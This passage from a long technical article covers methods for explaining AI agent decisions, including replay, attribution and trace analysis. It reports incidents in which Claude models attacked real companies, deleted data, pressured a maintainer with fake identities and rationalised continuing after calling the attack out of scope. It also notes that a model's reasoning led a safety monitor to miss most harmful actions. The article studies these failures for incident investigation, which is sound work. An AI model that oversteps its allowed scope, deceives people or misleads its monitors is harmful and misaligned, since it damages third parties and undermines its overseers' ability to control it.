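Mahale's own solution is to reuse the original run's random numbers for all the later steps, so that irrelevant steps have an effect of exactly zero. But the retrieval also has an effect of zero in about one run in ten, when the fourth step reverses its value and the two influences on the outcome cancel. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant.

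When Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of this kind, it selected the fourth step every time. The method with reused random numbers gave the retrieval the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale regards both answers as defensible, because Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, while the other method identifies the step whose own action most affected the outcome. An engineer who names a decisive step should say which of these it is.

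If a run fails only when two mistakes both occur, as with the AND gates described earlier, redrawing either step can make the run succeed, so each looks fully responsible. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility, holding different sets of steps fixed and redrawing the others. In an artificial test, two equally responsible steps scored 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant one scored about 0, while the true total was 0.91. Shah and Mahale both validated their methods on artificial runs with known causes, so their accuracy on long runs of real agents is still unknown.

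The engineer also learns nothing from redrawing a step at which the model always makes the same choice. They can force a different action there, but an action the model would never take may be a poor test. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Thought Branches* when they inserted sentences into models' written reasoning to discourage blackmail in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had almost no effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. After an outside sentence, the models' reasoning often continued as if the sentence weren't there or soon returned to its earlier course. This is another reason to take the alternative plan from the agent's own replays.

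The decisive step can also be the last one. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested this on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which agents gather medical evidence and then give a diagnosis. For each agent, it took 10 runs of each of 20 cases and resampled only the final diagnosis, 10 times per run. The evidence gathered earlier mostly determined the diagnosis. But for weaker agents, the diagnosis was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs, so looking for an earlier mistake in those runs could waste time.

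### What the engineer needs to have saved

An ordinary log of messages and tool calls lets an engineer put the steps in order, but it is usually not enough to rerun them. Replay and attribution need the following:

- **The exact context before each step**, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and any notes from memory. If the software shortened the history to fit the model's limit, the engineer needs the shortened version.
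- **The tokens the model sampled**, including its reasoning, with the temperature and other sampling settings. The temperature controls how random the sampling is.
- **Every tool result**, with the time and the state of whatever the tool read. A replay that reads today's version of a file tests a different situation.
- **The version of the model**, its numerical precision, and the software and hardware that ran it.
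- **The version of the SAE**, the layer it reads and the reference values for its features.

Mahale's method also needs the random numbers, and each one must depend only on its place in the run. With an ordinary generator, a replay that draws one extra number would shift all the later ones. Mahale calls this requirement "free at design time and impossible to add afterwards".

Replays must not repeat a tool's changes to the outside world. To replay the deletion a hundred times, the engineer needs a copy of the repository or a simulated delete command. Mahale proposes that developers declare in advance which tools are safe to run again, and that the replay software refuse to run the others and record each refusal. Shah used only simulated tools.

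The saved data may also be gone by the time somebody asks for an explanation. Mahale points out that the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the technical documentation of high-risk systems for ten years, but the logs for only "at least six months".

### Why a replay can differ from the original

At normal temperatures, replays differ because the model samples its tokens at random, so we can count how often each outcome occurs. But replays often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

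Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces different outputs from identical requests to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, can change the order in which it adds numbers for each request. Identical requests can therefore produce slightly different logits, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the model can pick a different one.

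Once one token differs, everything after it may differ too. In a Thinking Machines test that Mahale describes, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, all of which shared the same first 102 tokens. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. A change of graphics card or software version can still alter the result.

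Agents can diverge even sooner. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of the coding model DeepSWE-preview and found that they first differed at a median of token 5 at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) warns that providers of hosted models may also update the model or its software without telling users.

Attribution avoids most of this problem, because the engineer can feed the saved tokens back into the model instead of generating them again. Small rounding differences in the activations remain and could switch a feature on or off if it is close to its threshold. The problem affects replay counts more, so an engineer should first replay the unchanged run and measure how often the agent repeats its original actions. Shah reports this as an action-match rate, and Mahale argues that researchers should not report any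 effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays.

### Explanations from the trace alone

Many engineers have neither the model's weights nor a way to rerun the agent, so they have to explain its decisions from the execution trace. Researchers have recently developed several ways to do this, but they use words such as "faithful" differently. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence from interventions, from behavioural faithfulness, which people can assess from traces. An explanation can match everything in a trace and still be wrong about what caused the agent's decision.

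Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution with trace-based diagnosis. They collected 50 runs of an airline customer-service benchmark with o4-mini and 33 runs of a web-research benchmark with GPT-4.1. They had GPT-5 check each trace, with the run's outcome hidden, for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. In the airline runs, GPT-5 found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The paper's abstract reports this relative difference as a 49% reduction.

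These percentages correspond to only 16 runs with the problem and 34 without it. They imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's results table lists 28 and 22. The web-research benchmark had only two successes, too few for a useful comparison.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict success from GPT-5's six judgements, then computed Shapley-based scores for that classifier, not for the agent's activations. They conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose failures in agent runs. But their scores show which kinds of problem predict failure across many runs, so they could hardly have shown what went wrong in a particular one. The study supports reading the trace before drawing conclusions from aggregate scores, but provides no evidence about SAE features. For agents, its tests of faithfulness are consistency under replay and the statistical link between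 the judgements and success, but they carried out only the statistical analysis.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains each run. The system first divides the user's goal into requirements. At each step, a language model judges from the agent's next action whether the agent is treating a requirement as settled. The model also looks for evidence in the agent's text and in tool results, and must cite the exact place in the trace. Ordinary code then rejects invalid references and classifies the result. If the agent in the branch example acted as though it had approval, but the trace contained no evidence of approval, the system would label that requirement "ungrounded". Finally, a language model turns the structured report into a readable account.

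They applied this to 548 traces of agents answering questions. For 32 of these, people built a reference report directly from the trace. The system reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the same form in one go. An entry with even one wrong detail counted as an error. People judged all 32 of the final accounts at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with 48% of accounts written by prompting the model directly.

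Vineis and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the trace supports it. Their system can establish that the agent acted without evidence of approval, which may be all an engineer needs to fix the problem. It can't establish why the agent did so or use anything missing from the log.

### Small models as stand-ins

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, ask more specific questions about an action. For example, an agent might cancel a flight because a policy allows it, but take the reservation number from the customer's message. A single ranking of "important" steps would mix these two sources. Their benchmark, A3Bench, contains 1,396 questions about which policy a recorded action was based on, where one of its values came from, how an earlier failure led to it, or what led to unsafe behaviour. For each question,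 annotators marked the source step and the steps that carried the information forward.

The method is a form of gradient attribution that uses small open models (2 to 3 billion parameters) as stand-ins for the agent's model. Each stand-in reads the trace and chooses between the real action and an alternative that lacks the part in question. The method computes how sensitive this choice is to each token, gives more weight to tokens related to the question, and adds up the scores for each step. Three stand-ins rank the steps, and a slightly larger model picks the source if they disagree.

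On 1,041 test questions about a GPT-4.1 agent, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that only read the trace. The system was much better than Claude on questions about which policy was relevant (85.9% against 54.3%) but much worse on questions about where a value came from (36.5% against 67.7%).

In 73.3% of its mistakes about values, the system chose a later mention of the value and missed the step that introduced it. For example, one agent found a customer's ZIP code at step 12 and used it in an order at step 17, and the system named step 17 as the source. Such mistakes would also be a problem for the procedure at the start of this section, so someone following an attribution back through a run should check whether the highest-scoring passage merely repeats an earlier one.

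The stand-ins do not need to behave like the agent they explain. In a separate test on runs by Qwen3.5-9B, some stand-ins ranked the sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they often chose different actions. This makes the method practical for closed models, but it also suggests that the scores reflect relationships in the text that many models can detect, whether or not the acting model relied on them. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues say their task is distinct from finding causes inside the acting model. They count an answer as correct if it matches the annotation, and reviewers initially flagged 17.6% of the annotations because another source was also plausible.

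A language model can also read the trace and name the decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to find the error without which the run could have succeeded. The model answers this counterfactual question without rerunning anything. Its answer is a good candidate to test with a replay.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Written reasoning is the easiest explanation to obtain, and it can be persuasive even when it is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies it as a static sign and writes "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the text would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification. Written reasoning is faithful, by the paper's definition, if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined.

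Macar and colleagues tested whether the reasons models write down affect what the models do. They used a scenario in which a model can threaten to expose a man's affair, and collected 20 examples of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models. They resampled the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. Models often write a removed idea again a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared.

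Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. Removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, although a reader of the original text could easily have concluded that the model acted to save itself. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The experiment is good evidence that writing the self-preservation sentences did not drive the decision, but weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, because a motive could affect the activations without appearing in the text.

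In another experiment, they studied influences that the reasoning leaves out. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 cases where it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of each piece of reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often with the hint. Similarly, the old line in the maintenance log could have shaped the agent's plan even if the plan never referred to it.

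*Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that it is still hard to predict when a model will leave a cause out of its reasoning. Evidence from inside the model can sometimes reveal the omission. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes cases from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model invented plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. This was visible in the attribution graph but not in the text.

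### Choosing a source for each question

| Source | Question it can answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | What did the agent do, and what information did it have? | Doesn't show which information affected the decision |
| Replay | Which step or passage made the outcome more likely? | Doesn't show how the model used the passage |
| Written reasoning | What reasons did the model write down before acting? | Can omit real causes and include reasons that had little effect |
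| Features | What inside the model favoured this action at this step? | Covers one decision and depends on the SAE and its labels |

Feature attribution requires the model's weights, but replay doesn't, so a company that uses a hosted model can replay a run as long as the provider still offers the same version. Feature attribution is most useful for questions that replay leaves open. In the worked example, replay can show that one line of the log led to the deletion. The agent might have understood the line as permission to delete this branch, or it might just have copied the phrase "cleared for removal" into its plan. Different features would probably carry the line's influence in each case, and testing them as in a single decision could help show which happened. A clearer log might prevent the next deletion if the agent misunderstood whose branches the line was about, but if it copies phrases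 into its plans without checking them, other documents could cause the same mistake.

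## Feature evidence in investigations of real incidents

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components, such as features, and working out how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that could make AI safer within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

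Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", or on which parts of the context drove its decisions. Feature attribution is meant to answer questions like these, but Lindsey does not yet consider the team's tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

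Anthropic published investigations of two such episodes in September and October 2026, and Lindsey cites both as examples of the team's recent work. In the September investigation, the evidence from inside the models came from tools that turn activations into words, and none came from SAE features.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations

The September investigation covers four incidents that occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it.

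Anthropic had described three of the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation, as it had regularly written in its reasoning. About six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude wrote.

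In all four cases, Anthropic used the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions. The table shows what each model did and which other kinds of evidence Anthropic reported.

| Model | What it did | Evidence from activations | Replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and got into a real company's database | Weak signs of unstated doubt and of rationalization | Yes |
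| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after losing access to its assigned target | Weak signs of rationalization | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and deleted data | None | Yes |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's system after failing to end a task that had become impossible | None | No |

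Anthropic edited the text the models read in its replays but reported no changes to their activations. The replays therefore tested which information affected the models' actions, but not whether the signals Anthropic found in the activations had any effect.

### Turning activations into words

The main internal tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. An NLA has two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for close reproductions.

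An SAE's features need labels, whereas an NLA produces readable text directly. This saves a step but makes mistakes harder to isolate, because the text combines the measurement with its interpretation. With an SAE, an engineer can correct a wrong label and keep the measurement.

NLA training does not reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the results afterwards. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation. The researchers also checked their case studies with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents had to diagnose a deliberately misaligned model, agents with NLAs did better than agents using baseline methods. The cause is known in this test, but the test measures the success of the whole investigation. A description could contain false sentences and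 still help an investigator find the right answer.

Even a true sentence in the description shows only that the information was present in the activation. An engineer could test whether the information affected the agent's decision by deleting the sentence, running the second language model on both versions of the description, and subtracting the difference between the two results from the original activation. If the agent's preference changed more than it does after random edits of the same size, that would be evidence that the decision depended on the information. Anthropic reports no test of this kind for the four incidents.

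Its second tool was the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the activation resembles those that usually come just before "perhaps". Anthropic warns that NLAs can make things up and that single-word scores are hard to interpret. When both tools point to similar concepts, it considers this meaningful evidence that the activations encoded those concepts.

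### What Anthropic found in the activations

Mythos 5 usually described the internet it had reached as simulated, so Anthropic looked for signs of doubt that the model hadn't written down. The T-lens showed slightly elevated scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA descriptions also showed signs of doubt. Of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions indicating that something was real.

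Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text contained no mention of "real" and no doubts about the simulation, so the NLA was not simply repeating nearby words. But Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the 19% figure, and an NLA might also describe things as real in a run that takes place entirely in a simulation. The word "real" can also be ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which could mean the page belonged to a real company or only that it worked. Running the same analysis on a convincing simulation would make the figure easier to interpret.

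Anthropic also applied NLAs to the answers the model gave when researchers interrupted the saved run with questions. Among 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, 103 (4%) showed a stable sign of rationalization. One description read "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

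Anthropic also asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, and 10 of these 210 answers showed the rationalization signal. By comparison, Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. It doesn't report how many such answers there were. If they were the remaining 15 of the 225, finding none would mean little, because at a rate of 10 in 210, 15 answers would have about a 48% chance of containing no signal.

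Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive". In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic was more confident, writing that its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them. But according to the September investigation, testing before release had not warned the company of misalignment this severe.

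### What the replays added

The strongest evidence about causes came from changing what the models read. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, researchers added signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet had a much larger effect. With that line, the model never published the software by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

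In another experiment, a user message reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue a course of action because it had already started it.

A separate test supports the claim that the model's reasoning was biased. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. It could therefore recognise most of this evidence but rarely acknowledged it while working on the task.

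For Opus 4.7, the replays showed a different cause without the use of internal tools. The model correctly treated the company it attacked as real but also treated the attack as authorised. In the unmodified context, it accessed the company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this rate (67%). A notice on the system forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban in the user's message lowered it to 0%.

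Replays have their own weaknesses. They often started after the model had already done something harmful, which could make it more likely to continue. In multi-turn replays, another Claude model made up the tool results, and language models graded the outcomes. Anthropic is more confident about comparisons between conditions than about the absolute rates, because a grader's mistakes are likely to affect both conditions.

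Researchers have the most experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than replays or internal tools. That experience probably reduces mistakes, but the July explanation was wrong because it relied on written reasoning.

Written reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Monitors that read activations could avoid this problem, although an NLA description might still repeat the model's justification. Lindsey also points to OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

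### Two investigations of a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. During one of its tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

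In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI first explained the model's behaviour largely by the conditions of the test. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and hadn't told the model not to deceive people. The task was hard, and in some runs the prompt wrongly suggested that there was no solution within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model sometimes acted the same way with the correct instructions. The Institute could not tell when the model understood that its actions had real effects.

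It published a second investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on October 23, the same day as Anthropic's. The researchers had access to the models' full written reasoning and based their conclusions on transcripts, replays and answers to questions. During long tasks, an agent's software replaces older messages with a summary. The researchers edited this summary and either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the people it was targeting.

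With about four edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. In Anthropic's own incident, too, signs that the target was real had changed Mythos 5's writing more than its actions, and only an explicit statement usually stopped the attack.

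Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They compiled 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, such as concluding that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for AI coding tools. Mythos 5 used more of these than any other model in the comparison, always to support the view that the maintainer was simulated. If it had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes would probably have pointed the other way. The researchers think the bias serves task completion, but they found this hard to analyse. They suggest that the model's answers and actions differed because its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

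The two organisations largely agree about the behaviour but disagree about its causes, especially why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement over whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

In the Institute's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But these newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

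Anthropic had stronger evidence about training, because it could change the training and compare the results. It trained one copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 on additional tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, including accepting failure when a task is impossible. This copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the misalignment, although it could not find a single root cause.

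This experiment intervenes on a possible cause, so it is much better evidence than the weak signals in the activations. But it doesn't fully answer the Institute's objection, because Anthropic measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, and the additional training could also have made the model better at recognising simulations.

Both organisations have asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, to review the evidence. Anthropic's agreement covers its four incidents, and the Institute is sharing the transcripts from its test. Neither organisation's explanation includes findings from these reviews.

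### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts in a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that describes how much each number in one vector changes when a number in another vector changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which turns an activation into scores for words.

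Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy slopes at some positions can distort the average. For example, if one entry in the table is 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 at three positions and −7 at a fourth, the average is −1, so the lens gets the sign wrong for three of the four. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a separate map for each group and learns a weight for each map. In practice, this mostly means discarding groups that give poor results.

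In tests, the J++ lens was better at finding the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning, though this finding was reported as preliminary. It is some evidence of faithfulness, but an agent's past decision is harder to explain because investigators don't know in advance which concepts they should find. The lens also describes what a direction typically does across many texts, which may not be what it did before one particular tool call.

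### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from full explanations a year before Anthropic's announcement. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work that researchers can test on current ones. The team now wants to judge its methods on objective tasks that stand in for specific safety goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team also chooses problems by how much they matter for making artificial general intelligence go well and by what the team is best placed to do.

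Nanda's main example came from Anthropic, where researchers had steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated and found that simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The argument implies that a complicated explanation should have to outperform simpler methods on a task with a measurable result, but not that internal evidence is useless.

Steering of this kind could help resolve the disagreement about newer Claude models. Researchers could suppress Mythos 5.1's awareness of being tested and repeat the simulated scenarios. If it then attacked nearly as often as Mythos 5, its better behaviour would seem to depend on recognising tests. If it still rarely attacked, better training would be the more likely explanation. As in other steering experiments, researchers would need to use random vectors of the same size as a control.

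### Explaining an incident quickly

Anthropic published its first account nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment. To work quickly, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident became known only in August, so the first account was incomplete as well as wrong about the likely cause.

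The July claim about Claude's beliefs was plausible because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated. An NLA can produce an equally plausible explanation for the opposite conclusion. A phrase like "building a justification for continuing" reads almost like a confession, and a reader could easily forget that another language model wrote it. A feature number with a score is less persuasive, so engineers may treat it more carefully.

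Feature attribution would also have taken longer. Engineers need an SAE for the model and must test the scores and check the labels before relying on them. Adding one sentence to a saved context and replaying the run is much simpler. For Opus 4.7, such edits were enough to show that a clear ban on access would have stopped the attack. When time is short, an engineer should probably start with them.

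### When a developer investigates its own model

Anthropic built the models, chose the tools and decided which internal readings to publish. It also has an interest in the result, since better training is a more reassuring explanation for its newer models' behaviour than awareness of being tested. Its findings may still be right. It withdrew a claim that favoured Claude and admitted a mistake in its training, even though neither helps its reputation. But readers can't tell whether another selection of NLA descriptions would have supported a different conclusion.

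The Institute provides an outside view of the behaviour, but it worked closely with Anthropic, and the two discussed their findings during the investigation. The Institute's own decisions about the test also contributed to the incident. It had no information about how Anthropic trained the model, so it could not check the training-based explanation.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Anthropic released the transcript of Mythos 5's attack, so anyone can compare what the model wrote with what it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test how often the descriptions are wrong. To check the 44 actions where the descriptions contradicted the model's reasoning, a reviewer would need the activations from that run and the NLA that Anthropic used. In describing METR's access, Anthropic mentions further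 transcripts and interviews with employees who may share confidential information, but not activations.

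## Writing the record and judging whether it is adequate

METR and other outside reviewers can check only what a developer has kept. The developer's engineers depend on the same record if a problem comes back months later. They need it to reproduce the agent's action, find the cause, choose a repair and check that the repair worked. Feature attributions help with some of these tasks much more than with others.

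### What engineers need from a record

An attribution doesn't help engineers reproduce an action. They need the saved context, sampled tokens and tool results described earlier, both to reproduce the action and to recompute the attribution.

Attributions are meant to find causes, but an SAE may lack the features needed to do so. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a web agent, giving it a list of the actions available on each live webpage. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model chose something that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have. The SAE features that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers suspect that SAEs trained on ordinary text lack features for concepts that matter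 only when a model acts in an environment. They tried one SAE at one layer and ranked its features by activity, so a better-chosen SAE or a gradient-based score might have worked better.

The information the agent used to choose a valid action also varied from step to step. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions with noise, the agent changed its choice if the list was its only source. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its history. An engineer who tested only the list would wrongly conclude that the list didn't matter in those steps.

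Choosing a repair is a separate problem, because a change that fixes one action can break others. The researchers trained a probe to recognise invented actions and steered the agent along the probe's direction. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. Overall, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.6%. But the steering lost much of its effect when they changed the list from JSON to a numbered list.

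In this case, engineers could also do without internal evidence. A few lines of code could reject any action that isn't on the list, although the agent would still have to find a useful action. Attributions help more when no simple rule separates good actions from bad ones.

To check a repair, engineers need to replay the original case and try new ones, including cases where the agent was right to act. The repair did badly on one such case, the numbered list. An attribution can sometimes show why a repair is fragile. Suppose an engineer removes the misleading line from the maintenance log and the agent stops deleting the branch. If another document still strongly activates the same features, a small change elsewhere could bring the deletions back. But the evidence that the repair worked is still the number of deletions in the replays.

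### Five conditions for an audit

Auditors, unlike engineers, want to know whether the agent broke a rule and who was responsible. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that a defensible answer has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part sets one condition that the record must meet.

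| Condition | What the record needs | What an attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Every relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Nothing |
| Lifecycle coverage | The phases around the action, including retries, approvals and handoffs | Nothing |
| Policy checkability | Every field needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule | Almost nothing |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the user through agents and tools to the result | Evidence about which text influenced the agent |
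| Evidence integrity | Protection against unnoticed changes | Nothing |

A log that records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result doesn't meet the first condition. The record doesn't need to cover the model's internal activity. Nian and colleagues write that the relevant unit is actions such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, "not every latent model state".

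Lifecycle coverage matters because the same action can look different in context. In one example, an agent sends an email after a policy check blocked its first attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or worked around the check.

A policy check has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a rule depends on a field that the record lacks, the result is the third, however many other entries there are. For example, an auditor can check the rule that an agent may delete a branch only after the user approves if the trace records approvals. If it doesn't, a feature labeled "deletion needs approval" can't replace the missing record, because it would show at most that the agent represented the rule, not whether the user had approved.

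Attributions can add to an account of responsibility. The chain of calls behind the deleted branch runs from the user to the agent to the delete command. It leaves out the colleague whose old line in the maintenance log made the deletion more likely. Attribution and replay together could reveal that influence, but it doesn't make the colleague responsible, since the line was about other branches.

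Nian and colleagues rate protection against tampering on four levels, from no protection to digital signatures that outsiders can verify. A signature on a file of attribution scores shows that nobody has changed the scores since the file was signed, but not that they were right.

### The minimal explanation packet

Researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto have proposed a standard format, the minimal explanation packet. In the version by Chaduvula and colleagues, it has three parts: the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how reliable it is. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is a trace linking the agent's reasoning to its actions. The context includes the user's request and the tool results, and the reliability signals come from replays and checks for problems such as using the wrong tool.

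Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, give a longer list with six components:

- a summary of the plan, including the alternatives the agent rejected
- references to the documents it retrieved
- the inputs, outputs and errors of its tools
- the safety rules it triggered and any disparities between groups of people
- signatures and timestamps
- estimates of the energy and computing it used

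They also sketch a gate that releases an agent's decision only if the packet is signed and matches the trace, the plan agrees closely enough with the actions, and any disparity between groups is small. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and rolls the decision back.

This gate would probably have let the branch deletion through, because it checks consistency and the mistake was in the plan. The agent planned to remove old branches that were "cleared for removal" and then removed one, so its actions matched its plan. Raza and colleagues have not tested their packet in a deployed system or with users.

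The three-part version is easier to adapt to feature attributions. The scores would be the explanation, and the saved context, the SAE and the reference values would be the evidence. Engineers should use the results of interventions as the reliability signals, because a replay that reproduces the deletion doesn't show that the scores explain it.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The verbs in a record can also mislead. An engineer who writes that a feature "drove" a deletion may know only that the feature was active at the time. One remedy is to allow each verb only when the engineer has evidence to support it.

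| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The encoder gave the feature a nonzero coefficient at this step | "was active" |
| The feature's activity separated deletions from other actions on new steps | "predicted deletions" |
| Removing the feature at the saved decision switched the agent's choice | "changed the action when removed" |
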